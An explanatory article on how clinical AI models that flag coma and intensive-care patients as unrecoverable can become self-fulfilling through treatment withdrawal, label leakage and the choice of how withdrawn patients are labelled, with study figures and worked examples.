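# Self-fulfilling prognoses when clinical AI flags patients as unrecoverable

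## What it means for a model to flag a patient as unrecoverable

Clinical prediction models use measurements such as vital signs, blood tests, scans and recordings of brain activity to estimate what will happen to a patient. Some mark certain patients as having little or no chance of recovery. An unrecoverable flag is any such output, whether a label, a score above a threshold, or the detection of a state that no treatment is thought to reverse.

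When a model flags a patient as unrecoverable, doctors who believe the flag may stop a ventilator or decide against a risky treatment, and the patient then dies. The flag can therefore be a self-fulfilling prognosis, which is a prediction that raises the chance of the outcome it predicts by changing what people do. The idea is older than machine learning, and much of the medical writing on it concerns people in a coma after cardiac arrest.

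*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a fictional patient named Hans. Hans is 62 when his heart stops. Doctors restart it, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he does not wake. Intensive care keeps him alive for a few days while the doctors run the best tests they have, and the results point to severe brain damage. The doctors expect that if he ever woke, he would have a lasting disorder of consciousness and an extremely poor quality of life. They and his family agree to stop life support, and Hans dies. The tests may well have been right, but if they were wrong, nobody will find out, because his death would have looked the same either way.

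### Stopping treatment

Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment means stopping ventilation, blood-pressure drugs or other support, usually because recovery seems unlikely or because the patient would not have wanted the life they could expect if they survived. It is one form of treatment limitation, which ranges from a do-not-resuscitate order to comfort care only.

Withdrawing treatment is often the right decision, and often the one the patient would have wanted. Mertens and colleagues assume that it can be highly reasonable, and their argument does not depend on Hans's doctors having done wrong. Continuing treatment also carries a risk, because the patient may regain consciousness but never a life that he or she would accept.

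More than 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, many of them in coma, according to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025). Doctors must first work out who can still wake, which is called neuroprognostication. Resuscitation Council UK recommends combining bedside examination, electrical tests of the brain and nerves, blood markers and imaging. Relatives or other surrogates then mostly follow the doctors' judgement, continuing treatment if the doctors see a good chance of recovery and choosing a comfortable death if they see none. Schoeffer and colleagues studied 2,676 patients at one American centre, of whom 1,650 (62%) died after life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn.

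*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a German study, found that almost all deaths from brain injury followed the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. German guidelines recommend withdrawal when the prognosis is poor. When it is "very likely poor", they call for a discussion that takes the patient's presumed wishes into account. But staff also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. A model's prediction of a poor outcome could plausibly matter most for patients like these, because the other evidence is inconclusive.

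### The systems that produce such flags

Mortality scores estimate the chance that a patient will die within some period. Hospitals can use them to ration a demanding treatment or to prompt a referral to palliative care. Palliative care can run alongside treatment of the disease, so a referral does not itself limit treatment, but it can open the conversation in which people decide to do so. Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026) list the self-fulfilling prognosis among the failures peculiar to end-of-life care in *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in that field. They tried the checklist on four published studies and found that none reported a safeguard against self-fulfilling prognoses. The gap matters mainly for two of the studies, which concerned a prognostic model and a trial of a decision-support tool. The other two concerned a documentation tool and a symptom-monitoring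 app.

Neuroprognostic models predict whether an unconscious patient with brain injury will recover. Researchers have built them using brain-wave recordings (EEG), heart tracings, imaging and ordinary clinical data. Most learn to predict the outcome at hospital discharge, but Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the chance of recovery if life support had continued, in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*.

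Futility tools, many of which are still proposals, are meant to help people decide whether a treatment is worth giving. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish quantitative futility, where the chance or size of the benefit is too low, from qualitative futility, where the treatment may work but the patient's quality of life afterwards would be too low. Their example of qualitative futility is surgery for a blocked bowel in a permanently unconscious patient. A model can estimate a probability, but it can't establish whether the threshold for futility should be 1% or 0.01%, and Prince and colleagues regard such thresholds as arbitrary. They think AI could help to settle disputes over futility if hospitals integrate and regulate it properly, but warn that it could make self-fulfilling judgements worse by taking in its own predicted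 outcomes as data.

Dead-end detectors come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns the long-run value of treatments from stored records without experimenting on patients. A dead-end is a state that leads to a bad outcome no matter what anyone does next.

### From prediction to the next training set

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) lists four conditions that must all hold for a prediction to fulfil itself: someone treats the prediction as credible, someone acts on it, the action can affect what happens to the patient, and the predicted outcome occurs because of that action.

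People often believe a prognosis without examining it. A family may trust it because they trust the doctor, and the doctor may trust it because it appears on a monitor and nobody on the ward checks how it was produced. Mertens calls the doctor's kind of trust default credibility, and thinks it may become the norm with automated tools, depending on how people design them. Telling the family what to expect counts as acting on the prediction, even if nobody switches anything off, because the family will consider it when they weigh the patient's wishes. A 1993 study of head-injured patients examined whether doctors treat patients differently after seeing a computer's prediction.

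A weather forecast lacks sensitivity. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) observes that predicting rain does not make it rain. But a patient who depends on a ventilator usually dies if a prognosis leads doctors to remove it. Mertens describes an exception, in which a patient whom doctors expect to die starts breathing unaided after they remove the ventilator. The patient's survival is an error signal because everyone can see that the prediction was wrong, whereas a death would not show whether the patient could have recovered on the ventilator.

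In the last step, patients' outcomes become training data. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case involving venovenous ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. The treatment is demanding and has serious complications, so a hospital decides not to offer it to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years, staff refuse ECMO to such patients, who die. Developers then retrain the model on data from those years, and it now predicts a 0% chance of survival, even though the disease hasn't changed.

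Feedback can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop that low, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A rise or fall in apparent accuracy after launch is therefore weak evidence about the model unless one also knows how staff responded to its predictions.

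### Prophecies that change the outcome and prophecies that do not

Mertens imagines two patients, Avery and Blake, who both die after doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis. Avery would have died anyway, so the prognosis affected only how the death came about. Mertens calls this an operative self-fulfilling prophecy. Blake would have survived without severe disability, so the prophecy is transformative because it changed the outcome from recovery to death.

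Older definitions treat Avery and Blake differently. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, meant a false belief that makes itself true, which covers Blake but not Avery. The ethicist Dominic Wilkinson preferred "self-reinforcing" for a prognosis that makes an already possible outcome more likely. *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2023) likewise defines the prophecy as one that raises the chance of the predicted outcome. That definition suits the bedside, because nobody there knows which patient is Avery and which is Blake, and stopping the ventilator raises the chance of death to near certainty for both.

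Afterwards, Avery's and Blake's records both show a flag, a withdrawal of treatment and a death. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing what continued treatment would have done, which nobody can now observe. Examining the brain post mortem may help in some cases, but otherwise even correct flags lose their value as evidence. Avery's death cannot count in the model's favour, because Blake's would have counted in the same way. This is why Mertens and colleagues want researchers to worry about operative cases too, although those patients lost no chance of recovery.

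When doctors are too optimistic about a patient, they continue treatment and everyone sees the patient do badly. Doctors therefore regularly see the results of misplaced optimism, which can be very distressing, but they can't recognise misplaced pessimism when withdrawing treatment has hidden the error. Mertens and colleagues suspect that this imbalance makes doctors' prognoses more pessimistic over time. The argument is plausible, but they do not measure whether this happens.

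### What machine learning adds

None of this requires a computer; Hans's doctors could have reached their prognosis unaided. De-Arteaga and Elmer reviewed the literature to see how machine learning might create or worsen the problem, and identified four mechanisms. They chose papers by expert judgement, so the result is a map of possible routes, with no estimate of how common each one is. Coma care and the ECMO case supply an example of each:

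- Past beliefs enter the data. Developers often label every patient who died after withdrawal as someone who could not have recovered, and a model trained that way, as Shen and colleagues point out, largely learns when doctors used to stop.
- People and machines reinforce each other. Doctors refuse ECMO because the score is low, the resulting deaths lower the next score, and the lower score makes the next refusal easier.
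- The model makes new mistakes. It misreads one patient's EEG, and the team stops treatment that it would otherwise have continued.
- Medical progress overtakes choices that were once correct. ECMO improves, but transplant patients never receive it, so no record shows that they might now survive.

Doctors' past beliefs are particularly hard to keep out of a study, even a careful one. Suppose researchers hide a new test's results from the treating doctors so that they cannot influence care. The doctors still rely on older tests. One of these checks whether the brain responds when a nerve is stimulated electrically, and Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that it wrongly indicates a poor outcome in 7.7% of the patients who would recover if treatment continued. Each time this error leads doctors to withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and if the new test made the same mistake, the researchers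 count its prediction as correct.

Medical progress can also leave a model out of date. People can rewrite a hand-made rule as soon as practice changes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that a model trained on records can't be updated until new records are available. If the model's advice keeps anyone from trying the new practice on flagged patients, those records may never exist.

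### The basic measures of accuracy

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients in coma would recover if treatment continued. A model flags 610 of the 1,000, including 10 who would recover. These made-up numbers illustrate what each measure counts. The right-hand column shows the same patients and model when staff withdraw treatment from everyone flagged and all 610 die.

| | Treatment continues for everyone | Staff withdraw treatment from everyone flagged |
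|---|---|---|
| Flagged, does not recover | 600 | 610 |
| Flagged, recovers | 10 | 0 |
| Not flagged, does not recover | 200 | 200 |
| Not flagged, recovers | 190 | 190 |
| Sensitivity | 600 of 800 (75%) | 610 of 810 (75%) |
| Specificity | 190 of 200 (95%) | 190 of 190 (100%) |
| False-positive rate | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0 of 190 (0%) |

Sensitivity is the share of non-recovering patients whom the model flagged. Specificity is the share of recovering patients whom it did not flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of recovering patients whom it did. "Positive" refers to the flag, so a false positive is a patient who was flagged as unrecoverable but recovered.

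The false-positive rate is 5%, but the share of flagged patients who would have recovered is 10 in 610, or about 1.6%, and that share would change with the mix of patients. In the right-hand column, the same ten people are counted as apparently correct flags, so the false-positive rate drops to zero even though the model has not improved.

All these figures depend on the threshold. Discrimination summarises performance across all thresholds, usually as the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who does not recover as worse off than a randomly chosen patient who does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

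A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens to patients, so that about 5 in 100 of those given a 5% chance of recovery do recover. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If every predicted chance of recovery were halved, the ranking and therefore the AUC would stay the same, but a patient at 1.6% would fall to 0.8%. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, clinicians often use 1% as the threshold when they decide whether to continue treatment, so the error would put that patient below the threshold without changing the AUC. Shen and colleagues accordingly treat calibration as no less important than discrimination. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can even keep good discrimination in use while the decisions based on it harm patients.

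Checking a model's calibration requires comparing its predictions with observed outcomes. When a patient's treatment is stopped, no one can observe whether the patient would have recovered had it continued, so researchers cannot tell from the death whether the chance of recovery was 1% or 20%.

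## Checking how patients in the training data died, and deciding how to count withdrawn treatment

When a patient dies after life-sustaining treatment is withdrawn, the death doesn't show whether they could have recovered. Anyone who builds or reviews a flag for unrecoverable patients therefore needs to know how many deaths in the training data happened this way, and what the developers assumed about them. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, for example, covers adults with traumatic brain injury at two Dutch trauma centres, where 29% died in hospital and 71% of those deaths followed withdrawal. A model trained on the label "died in hospital" would treat all those deaths as the same event.

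### Fields to extract

An audit needs more than the date of death. The main fields, where a hospital records them, are these:

| Field | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Code status, with the time of every change | When staff began to limit treatment, and how far |
| Comfort-care orders and palliative-care consultations, with times | Whether the team had already changed its aims when the model made its prediction |
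| Which treatment stopped, or never started, and when | Whether the patient had a full attempt at treatment |
| Reason for the decision | Whether it followed from a poor prognosis or from wishes the patient had already stated |
| Cause and time of death | Whether the patient died of brain death, organ failure or another cardiac arrest, or after withdrawal |
| Time of awakening, and last examination before withdrawal | How long anyone could observe the patient's recovery |
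| Any prediction that clinicians saw | Whether a model may have influenced the outcome |

Code status is the standing instruction on which treatments staff may give, from full therapy down to comfort measures only. It helps to record withheld and withdrawn treatment separately, because a single yes-or-no field for treatment limitation would merge two groups of patients that can differ. In *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care*, staff limited treatment for 174 of 694 patients. The 50 for whom they withheld treatment were older and had more chronic illness than the rest. The 124 from whom they withdrew it had lower coma scores on arrival and more severe acute illness.

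Clinical trial data often lack the same fields. Taran, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes*, reviewed 69 randomised trials in acute brain injury from ten leading journals. Only 17 reported how many patients had treatment withdrawn, 10 gave reasons and 9 gave the timing. Withdrawal preceded a median of 66% of deaths in the trials that recorded it.

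### Diagnosis codes that give away the outcome

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information about the outcome that nobody would have when making the prediction. Diagnosis codes are a common source. Hospitals assign these codes largely for billing, can revise them during the stay and finalise them only after discharge, so the codes describe how an admission ended as well as how it began.

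Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much a model can gain from this. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from one Boston hospital, with 422,534 admissions, 2.0% of which ended in death. They trained three common types of model to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, blood tests or drugs. The AUCs ranged from 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that could use the rest of the record.

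The most predictive codes show why. Brain death, which nearly restates the outcome, was among the strongest predictors in one model. Two other codes are more troublesome for a flag that marks patients as unrecoverable, because they record what people decided to do. The code for do-not-resuscitate status ranked first in one model and second in another, and the code for a palliative-care encounter ranked first in one of those models and fourth in the other. A model that relies on these codes predicts death partly from the decision to stop trying to prevent it. If developers later replaced the codes with live orders, the flag would tend to appear just after the team had limited treatment, and the team might mistake it for independent confirmation of their decision.

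The error is common in prominent work. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 highly cited prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The review covered only these two public databases, so the researchers could not test their suspicion that private hospital data are no better.

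Length of stay can leak in the same way. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) replaces its earlier results with corrected ones after an audit of its model, which was meant to predict death 48 hours into intensive care. The audit found that the inputs included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until it ends.

Leakage also changes results substantially. *LeakBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build clinical models, takes its reference figures from an experiment by Bao and colleagues on hospital deaths. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model finds more of the deaths with fewer false alarms, rose from 0.242 with variables available at admission to 0.444 when the researchers added the leaked ones.

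Researchers disagree somewhat about the remedy. *LeakBench* accepts a diagnosis as valid at admission if the record marks it as present on admission. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders add this mark after they have assigned the codes, so a true statement about the patient on day one may have entered the record weeks later. They recommend using storage time, which is when an entry reached the electronic record. They also ask developers to fix the moment of prediction in advance and to publish a short statement of where each class of variable came from and when it became available. Storage time is the safer rule for a model that will run on live data, because a live system can use only the entries already stored when it makes a prediction.

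Another precaution is to use only data from early in the stay. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) warns that comfort-care orders and withdrawal of treatment near the end of a stay can reveal the death directly, and treats a window covering the first 48 hours as safe. The window removes later orders from the inputs but keeps any made in those 48 hours. It also leaves the outcome labels unchanged, so a death that followed withdrawal on day six still counts as a failure to recover.

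*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a model predicts death as staff disconnect the ventilator at the family's request, when everyone at the bedside already knows the outcome. The guide suggests defining the outcome more broadly, as death, transfer to palliative care or contact with a palliative team. That definition would suit a model for planning palliative services but would be a poor choice for an unrecoverable flag, because the care team's decision to involve palliative care would count as part of the evidence that the patient could not recover.

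### Treatment limitation in 190 American units

The eICU database, which researchers often use to train intensive-care models, records code status in its care-plan table. Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, used this data to study 136,236 admissions from 2014 and 2015. They compared actual deaths with those predicted by APACHE IVa, a widely used severity score based on first-day measurements, age, chronic illness and diagnosis. The score does not account for treatment limitation. A ratio of actual to predicted deaths above 1 means that more patients died than the score predicted.

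| Most restrictive code status in the first 24 hours | Admissions | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full therapy | 117,377 | 10.5% | 6.5% | 0.62 |
| Limits on resuscitation | 11,929 | 22.3% | 26.1% | 1.17 |
| Some other treatments ruled out | 689 | 26.2% | 31.9% | 1.22 |
| Comfort measures only | 878 | 39.6% | 74.1% | 1.87 |
| Not recorded | 5,363 | 11.2% | 8.8% | 0.78 |

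The score was out of date and predicted too many deaths overall, so the comparison between rows is more informative than any single ratio. Patients on comfort measures died about three times as often, relative to prediction, as patients on full therapy. There are two explanations, and both are probably partly true. Limiting treatment leads to deaths that treatment would have prevented or delayed. Doctors also limit treatment for patients who are sicker than the score can detect. Nyambod and colleagues could not separate the two, and they warn against reading their results as causal.

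The share of patients with a recorded limitation also varied widely between units, from zero to 27.5% among the 162 with at least 100 admissions. The researchers reweighted the patients so that the highest and lowest fifths of units matched on 12 characteristics, including age, severity, cancer and ventilation. The highest fifth still recorded limitations for 16.5% of patients, compared with 5.7% in the lowest. Some of that gap may come from record-keeping, or from differences in illness or patients' wishes that the 12 characteristics don't capture. If much of it reflects local custom, a model trained on data pooled from many units learns an average of their customs along with the course of disease.

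Adding code status to the score raised its AUC from 0.866 to 0.876. A developer who chose inputs by AUC alone would keep code status, which would build the team's decision into the prediction.

An early data window would not reliably exclude these decisions either. Among patients who received a comfort-care order on the first day, half had it within about 11 hours of reaching the unit. In 62% of cases the record had earlier specified full therapy. But the study counts only treatment limits set on the first day, and many withdrawals in coma after cardiac arrest come later, so an audit of data on coma patients has to follow code status through the whole stay.

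### What experts thought would have happened

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, tried to fill in the missing outcomes by asking specialists. They started with 3,707 patients treated at one American hospital after cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. They excluded patients awake on arrival, those whose arrest had a traumatic or neurological cause, and 325 whose treatment stopped because of wishes stated beforehand, since a prognosis does not drive that decision. This left 2,391 patients in a coma.

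Of these, 620 (26%) woke and left hospital alive, which counted as a good outcome even if they still depended on others. Another 340 (14%) had a clearly poor outcome: 246 met the criteria for brain death and 94 left hospital unresponsive. The outcome of the other 1,431 (60%) was uncertain. Of that group, 867 died after treatment was withdrawn following a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another arrest. The paper's summary wrongly describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal. The researchers included these 564 in the uncertain group because staff might have held back treatments such as dialysis without recording the decision.

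Thirty-eight experts from several countries reviewed the 1,431 cases in groups of three or four. They saw the original brain scans and EEGs, and could question a presenter who had the full record open. Each expert then independently estimated how likely the patient would have been to wake and leave hospital alive if life support had continued, using a seven-step scale from no chance to more likely than not. The main analysis used a threshold of 1%, which doctors in the group's earlier research had considered clinically relevant.

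| Threshold | All experts below it | Experts divided | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 (36.2%) | 686 (47.9%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 988 (69.0%) | 373 (26.1%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (85.8%) | 185 (12.9%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The main result is that for 913 patients (63.8%), at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. This figure is the sum of the two right-hand columns of the first row. It is not the share who would have recovered. If each of the 913 had a chance of exactly 1%, about nine would have woken.

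"At least one expert" is also a lenient criterion. Suppose three reviewers assess patients who have no chance, and each reviewer has a one-in-five probability of wrongly choosing an estimate above the threshold. If their errors are independent, at least one reviewer will make this mistake for 49% of these patients, or 59% with a fourth reviewer. In the study itself, requiring all reviewers to agree, which is a strict criterion, gives 15.9%. The median of all 4,381 individual estimates was below 1%. However, leaving out the three reviewers whose estimates differed most from their colleagues' made no significant difference to the result.

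Other features of the study probably lowered the estimates. The reviewers knew that the patients had died, which can easily make a death seem inevitable. They had also trained in hospitals where doctors don't find out that a prognosis was too pessimistic if treatment is withdrawn. Reviewers from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders did, perhaps because they shared its habits or because outsiders were less sure how the patients had been doing.

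To check the experts, the researchers showed them 34 cases again at least a year later, and the typical answer did not change. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put any of these patients' chances of recovery at 25% or less. So the experts can recognise patients who do well. But this second check gives little evidence about whether an estimate of 2% is accurate, and decisions to withdraw treatment are made in that range.

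The timing is perhaps the most useful result for someone auditing data. Half the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37. A quarter of the patients who had a good outcome took more than 91 hours to wake. Many withdrawals therefore happened at a stage when some patients who would recover were still in a coma.

### Evidence from brain injury and brain haemorrhage

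Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used data from TRACK-TBI, a study of patients with traumatic brain injury at 18 American trauma centres. They estimated each patient's propensity, meaning the probability of withdrawal given the patient's recorded characteristics. They then paired patients who died after withdrawal with patients who had a similar propensity but stayed on treatment.

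Of the 90 patients who died after treatment was withdrawn, 80 could be matched with patients who had stayed on treatment. The researchers had six-month outcomes for 56 of those who stayed on treatment, and 31 of them (55%) had died. More than 30% of the survivors, or at least eight of the 56 patients, had regained at least partial independence. None of the older and more severely injured patients had reached that level at six months, though a few had by twelve months.

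These are real outcomes, so they usefully supplement the experts' opinions. But there are few of them, and ten patients had no comparable match. The rest were matched only on what the study recorded. If doctors withdrew treatment because of something it didn't record, the matched patients were healthier than the match suggests.

Recovery can also come too late for the data to capture it. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), a hospital system's summary of research led by Shawn Eagle, reports that more than a third of patients who were fully dependent at three months had become at least partly independent by two years. Eagle adds that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until almost two weeks after the injury, while withdrawal often happens within three days. A label fixed at discharge or at three months would count many of these patients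 as failures, even if nobody had withdrawn treatment.

Brain haemorrhage raises the same problem through early do-not-resuscitate orders. Staff can write such an order within hours of arrival, before anyone knows how the patient will respond, and it may influence how aggressively they treat everything else. In the study of 190 units, half of the first-day limits on resuscitation came within two hours of admission, but that study covered all kinds of intensive-care patients. Taran and colleagues found that two of seven trials in intracranial haemorrhage, and neither of two in subarachnoid haemorrhage, reported how often staff withdrew treatment. None of the nine reported when or why staff withdrew it, so anyone building a model for these patients will probably have to extract the orders from hospital records.

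### Counting withdrawals as failures, or leaving them out

Once the audit has identified the withdrawals, the developer must decide what outcome to assign to those patients. Suppose that 400 patients share a bad sign, such as a particular EEG pattern. Staff withdraw treatment from 360 of them, and all 360 die. Ten of the other 40 recover. What is the chance that a patient with this sign will recover if treatment continues?

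| What the developer assumes about the 360 | Calculation | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None would have recovered | 10 of 400 | 2.5% |
| They were like the other 40, so the analysis can exclude them | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| A tenth would have recovered | 46 of 400 | 11.5% |
| Nothing | 10 to 370 of 400 | 2.5% to 92.5% |

Every row uses the same data. If *q* is the share of the 360 who would have recovered, the estimated recovery rate is (10 + 360*q*)/400, and the records contain no information about *q*. How withdrawals are counted can also change which patients the AI flags. If only one of the 40 had recovered, the estimate would be 0.25% with withdrawals counted as failures and 2.5% with them excluded, on opposite sides of the 1% threshold that clinicians often use.

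Counting withdrawals as failures to recover assumes that doctors never withdrew treatment from anyone who would have recovered. This rule is common and the easiest to apply. It can be right if the purpose is to predict how many patients will die under present practice, for instance to plan staffing. But an unrecoverable flag is supposed to establish which patients would not recover even if treatment continued, and the rule assumes this was true of everyone whose treatment was withdrawn.

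Excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn makes recovery look more likely than it is, because it treats them as similar to the patients who stayed on treatment. *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, by Healy, Edlow and Bodien, compares the two groups among intensive care patients in TRACK-TBI. The 90 patients whose treatment was withdrawn averaged 59 years of age, and the 1,302 others averaged 42. Surgeons had removed part of the skull to relieve pressure in 44% of the first group and 14% of the second. Exclusion also creates a practical problem, because a model trained only on patients who stayed on treatment must make predictions for new patients before anyone knows whose treatment will continue.

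De-Arteaga, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings*, accepted that drawback. To avoid copying doctors' mistakes, they trained an EEG model on 80 patients who had survived cardiac arrest and left hospital, half of them with a favourable recovery. They set the threshold so that the model would wrongly predict recovery for only 2.5% of those who did badly. At that threshold, it correctly identified about a third of those who did well. They also applied it to 31 patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment after at least 36 hours, and it marked five as very likely to recover.

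Nobody can check those five predictions. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that the model may perform worse on patients whose treatment was withdrawn if those patients differ from survivors. Because of this weakness, they designed the system to recommend only continuing treatment and otherwise leave the decision to doctors. They did not propose using a model to identify patients without hope of recovery, because neither of the models they examined could do so at an acceptably low error rate.

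### Censoring and weighting

Censoring treats the patient's outcome as unknown from the moment staff withdraw treatment. It still uses the time before withdrawal, when staff could see that the patient had not yet woken.

Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, compared this with the usual approach in 1,254 comatose patients at two American centres, 29% of whom woke. They used information available soon after arrival, including examination results, scans and EEG. One model was a Cox regression, which here estimated how quickly patients woke. Each time a patient wakes, the method compares that patient with everyone still under observation. A patient whose treatment stops on day three is included in these comparisons only until then. The other model was a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome. It counted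 every patient whose treatment was withdrawn before they woke as someone who did not wake.

The Cox model had an average AUC of 0.93 at the centre where the researchers built it and 0.83 at the other. When the researchers put both models' predictions on a common scale, the logistic model predicted systematically worse outcomes for patients at higher risk of withdrawal, as one would expect if it had partly learned when doctors stop treatment. The comparison can't establish which model was more accurate, because the patients for whom their predictions differ most are largely those whose outcome nobody saw.

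Censoring assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those whose treatment stopped had the same prospects as those who stayed on treatment. In the example, if staff withdrew treatment from all 360 patients before anyone woke, censoring would give a recovery rate of 25%, the same as excluding them. But suppose doctors withdrew treatment because they had noticed something that was never recorded in the database, such as a faint reflex disappearing overnight, and only 9 of the 360 would have recovered with continued treatment. The true rate would then be 19 of 400, or 4.75%, and the censored estimate would be about five times too high. A larger sample would not correct this error, because the patients who stayed on treatment would still have had better prospects than those whose treatment stopped.

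Recorded differences are easier to deal with. Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to patients who stayed on treatment although similar patients usually did not, so that they stand in for those whose outcome is missing. Suppose half of the 400 patients are young and half are old. Thirty of the young patients stay on treatment and nine of them recover (30%), while ten of the old patients stay on treatment and one recovers (10%). The method counts each of the 30 as 200/30 young patients and each of the ten as 20 old patients. This gives an estimate of 80 recoveries among the 400, or 20%, where simple exclusion gave 25%. Such estimates can be fragile, and here the figure for all 200 old patients depends on a single recovery.

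Healy and colleagues tested these methods on simulated patients with brain injury. They created 10,000 data sets of 500 patients each and set the true chance of at least partial independence at six months to 27.5%. They then varied the reason for withdrawing treatment.

| Withdrawal depends on | Exclude | Count as failures | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 27.5% | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| A poor outcome that was coming anyway | 36.9% | 27.5% | 34.8% |
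| Age | 30.0% | 22.4% | 27.5% |
| Six recorded characteristics | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| One unrecorded characteristic | 30.0% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| All seven | 34.1% | 25.4% | 28.2% |

No method is right in every row. If doctors withdraw treatment only from patients who would have done badly, counting withdrawals as failures is correct and weighting overestimates recovery. Healy and colleagues consider that unlikely, given how many people with severe injuries recover. They think the last row is closest to real practice, where doctors' preferences, hospital custom and family beliefs all influence the decision. Weighting had the smallest error there, but the simulation gave the unrecorded characteristic no more influence on recovery than any single recorded one. A stronger unrecorded characteristic would probably increase the error. The researchers advise against relying on the size of the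 errors, which depends on the numbers they chose for the simulation.

### Expert judgement and bounds

Expert review is one way to estimate *q* for each patient, and Shen and colleagues have trained models on judgements of this kind. The approach assumes that experts can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, which the cardiac arrest study could not verify. The developer also has to decide what to do when experts disagree, as they did about nearly half the patients at the 1% threshold. Elmer and colleagues warn that averaging the estimates may be meaningless if the experts reason from fundamentally different views of the patient. They suggest that the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates might give a credible range. Since most experts reviewed only a small share of the cases, a patient's label also depends partly on which experts reviewed that patient.

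Bounds avoid these assumptions by giving the lowest and highest values the data allow. For the cardiac arrest patients, the share with a good outcome could be anywhere from 26% to 86%. Elmer and colleagues regard such a range as too wide to be useful for prognosis, which is fair if the aim is to choose a threshold. Bounds are still worth calculating during an audit, because a reviewer can use them to see how much of a reported accuracy comes from the data and how much from the labelling rule. If the range is wide, a developer can narrow it by stating which values of *q* seem plausible and showing the result for each. In the example, values of 1%, 5% and 10% give recovery rates of 3.4%, 7% and 11.5%.

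### Predicting under a stated treatment

A doctor considering withdrawing treatment wants to know what would happen if it continued. But a model trained on past records usually estimates what happened to similar patients under whatever care they received. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025) that a model meant to inform a treatment decision should predict the outcome under each treatment being considered. They describe three common shortcuts that fail to do this.

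Adding treatment to a model as an input and then switching it on or off does not reliably show the treatment's effect. PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model from New Zealand, gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure drugs a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the entry to say that she takes no such drugs lowers her predicted risk to 11%. The drugs are not causing the difference. People who take them tend to have had high blood pressure already, and the model does not fully account for that. For the same reason, a developer can't set "treatment withdrawn" to "no" in a mortality model and take the result as the patient's prospects on continued treatment.

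Another approach is to train only on patients who received the treatment. In a review of 58 studies of ECMO models, all had done this. In eleven, the stated main purpose was to help decide who should start ECMO. But doctors had already selected the patients in the data, so the predictions may not hold for people doctors would have turned down.

The third option is to ignore treatment altogether. A well-known model of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low. A model that flags patients as unrecoverable can make the opposite error and rate a patient as hopeless because staff stopped treating similar patients.

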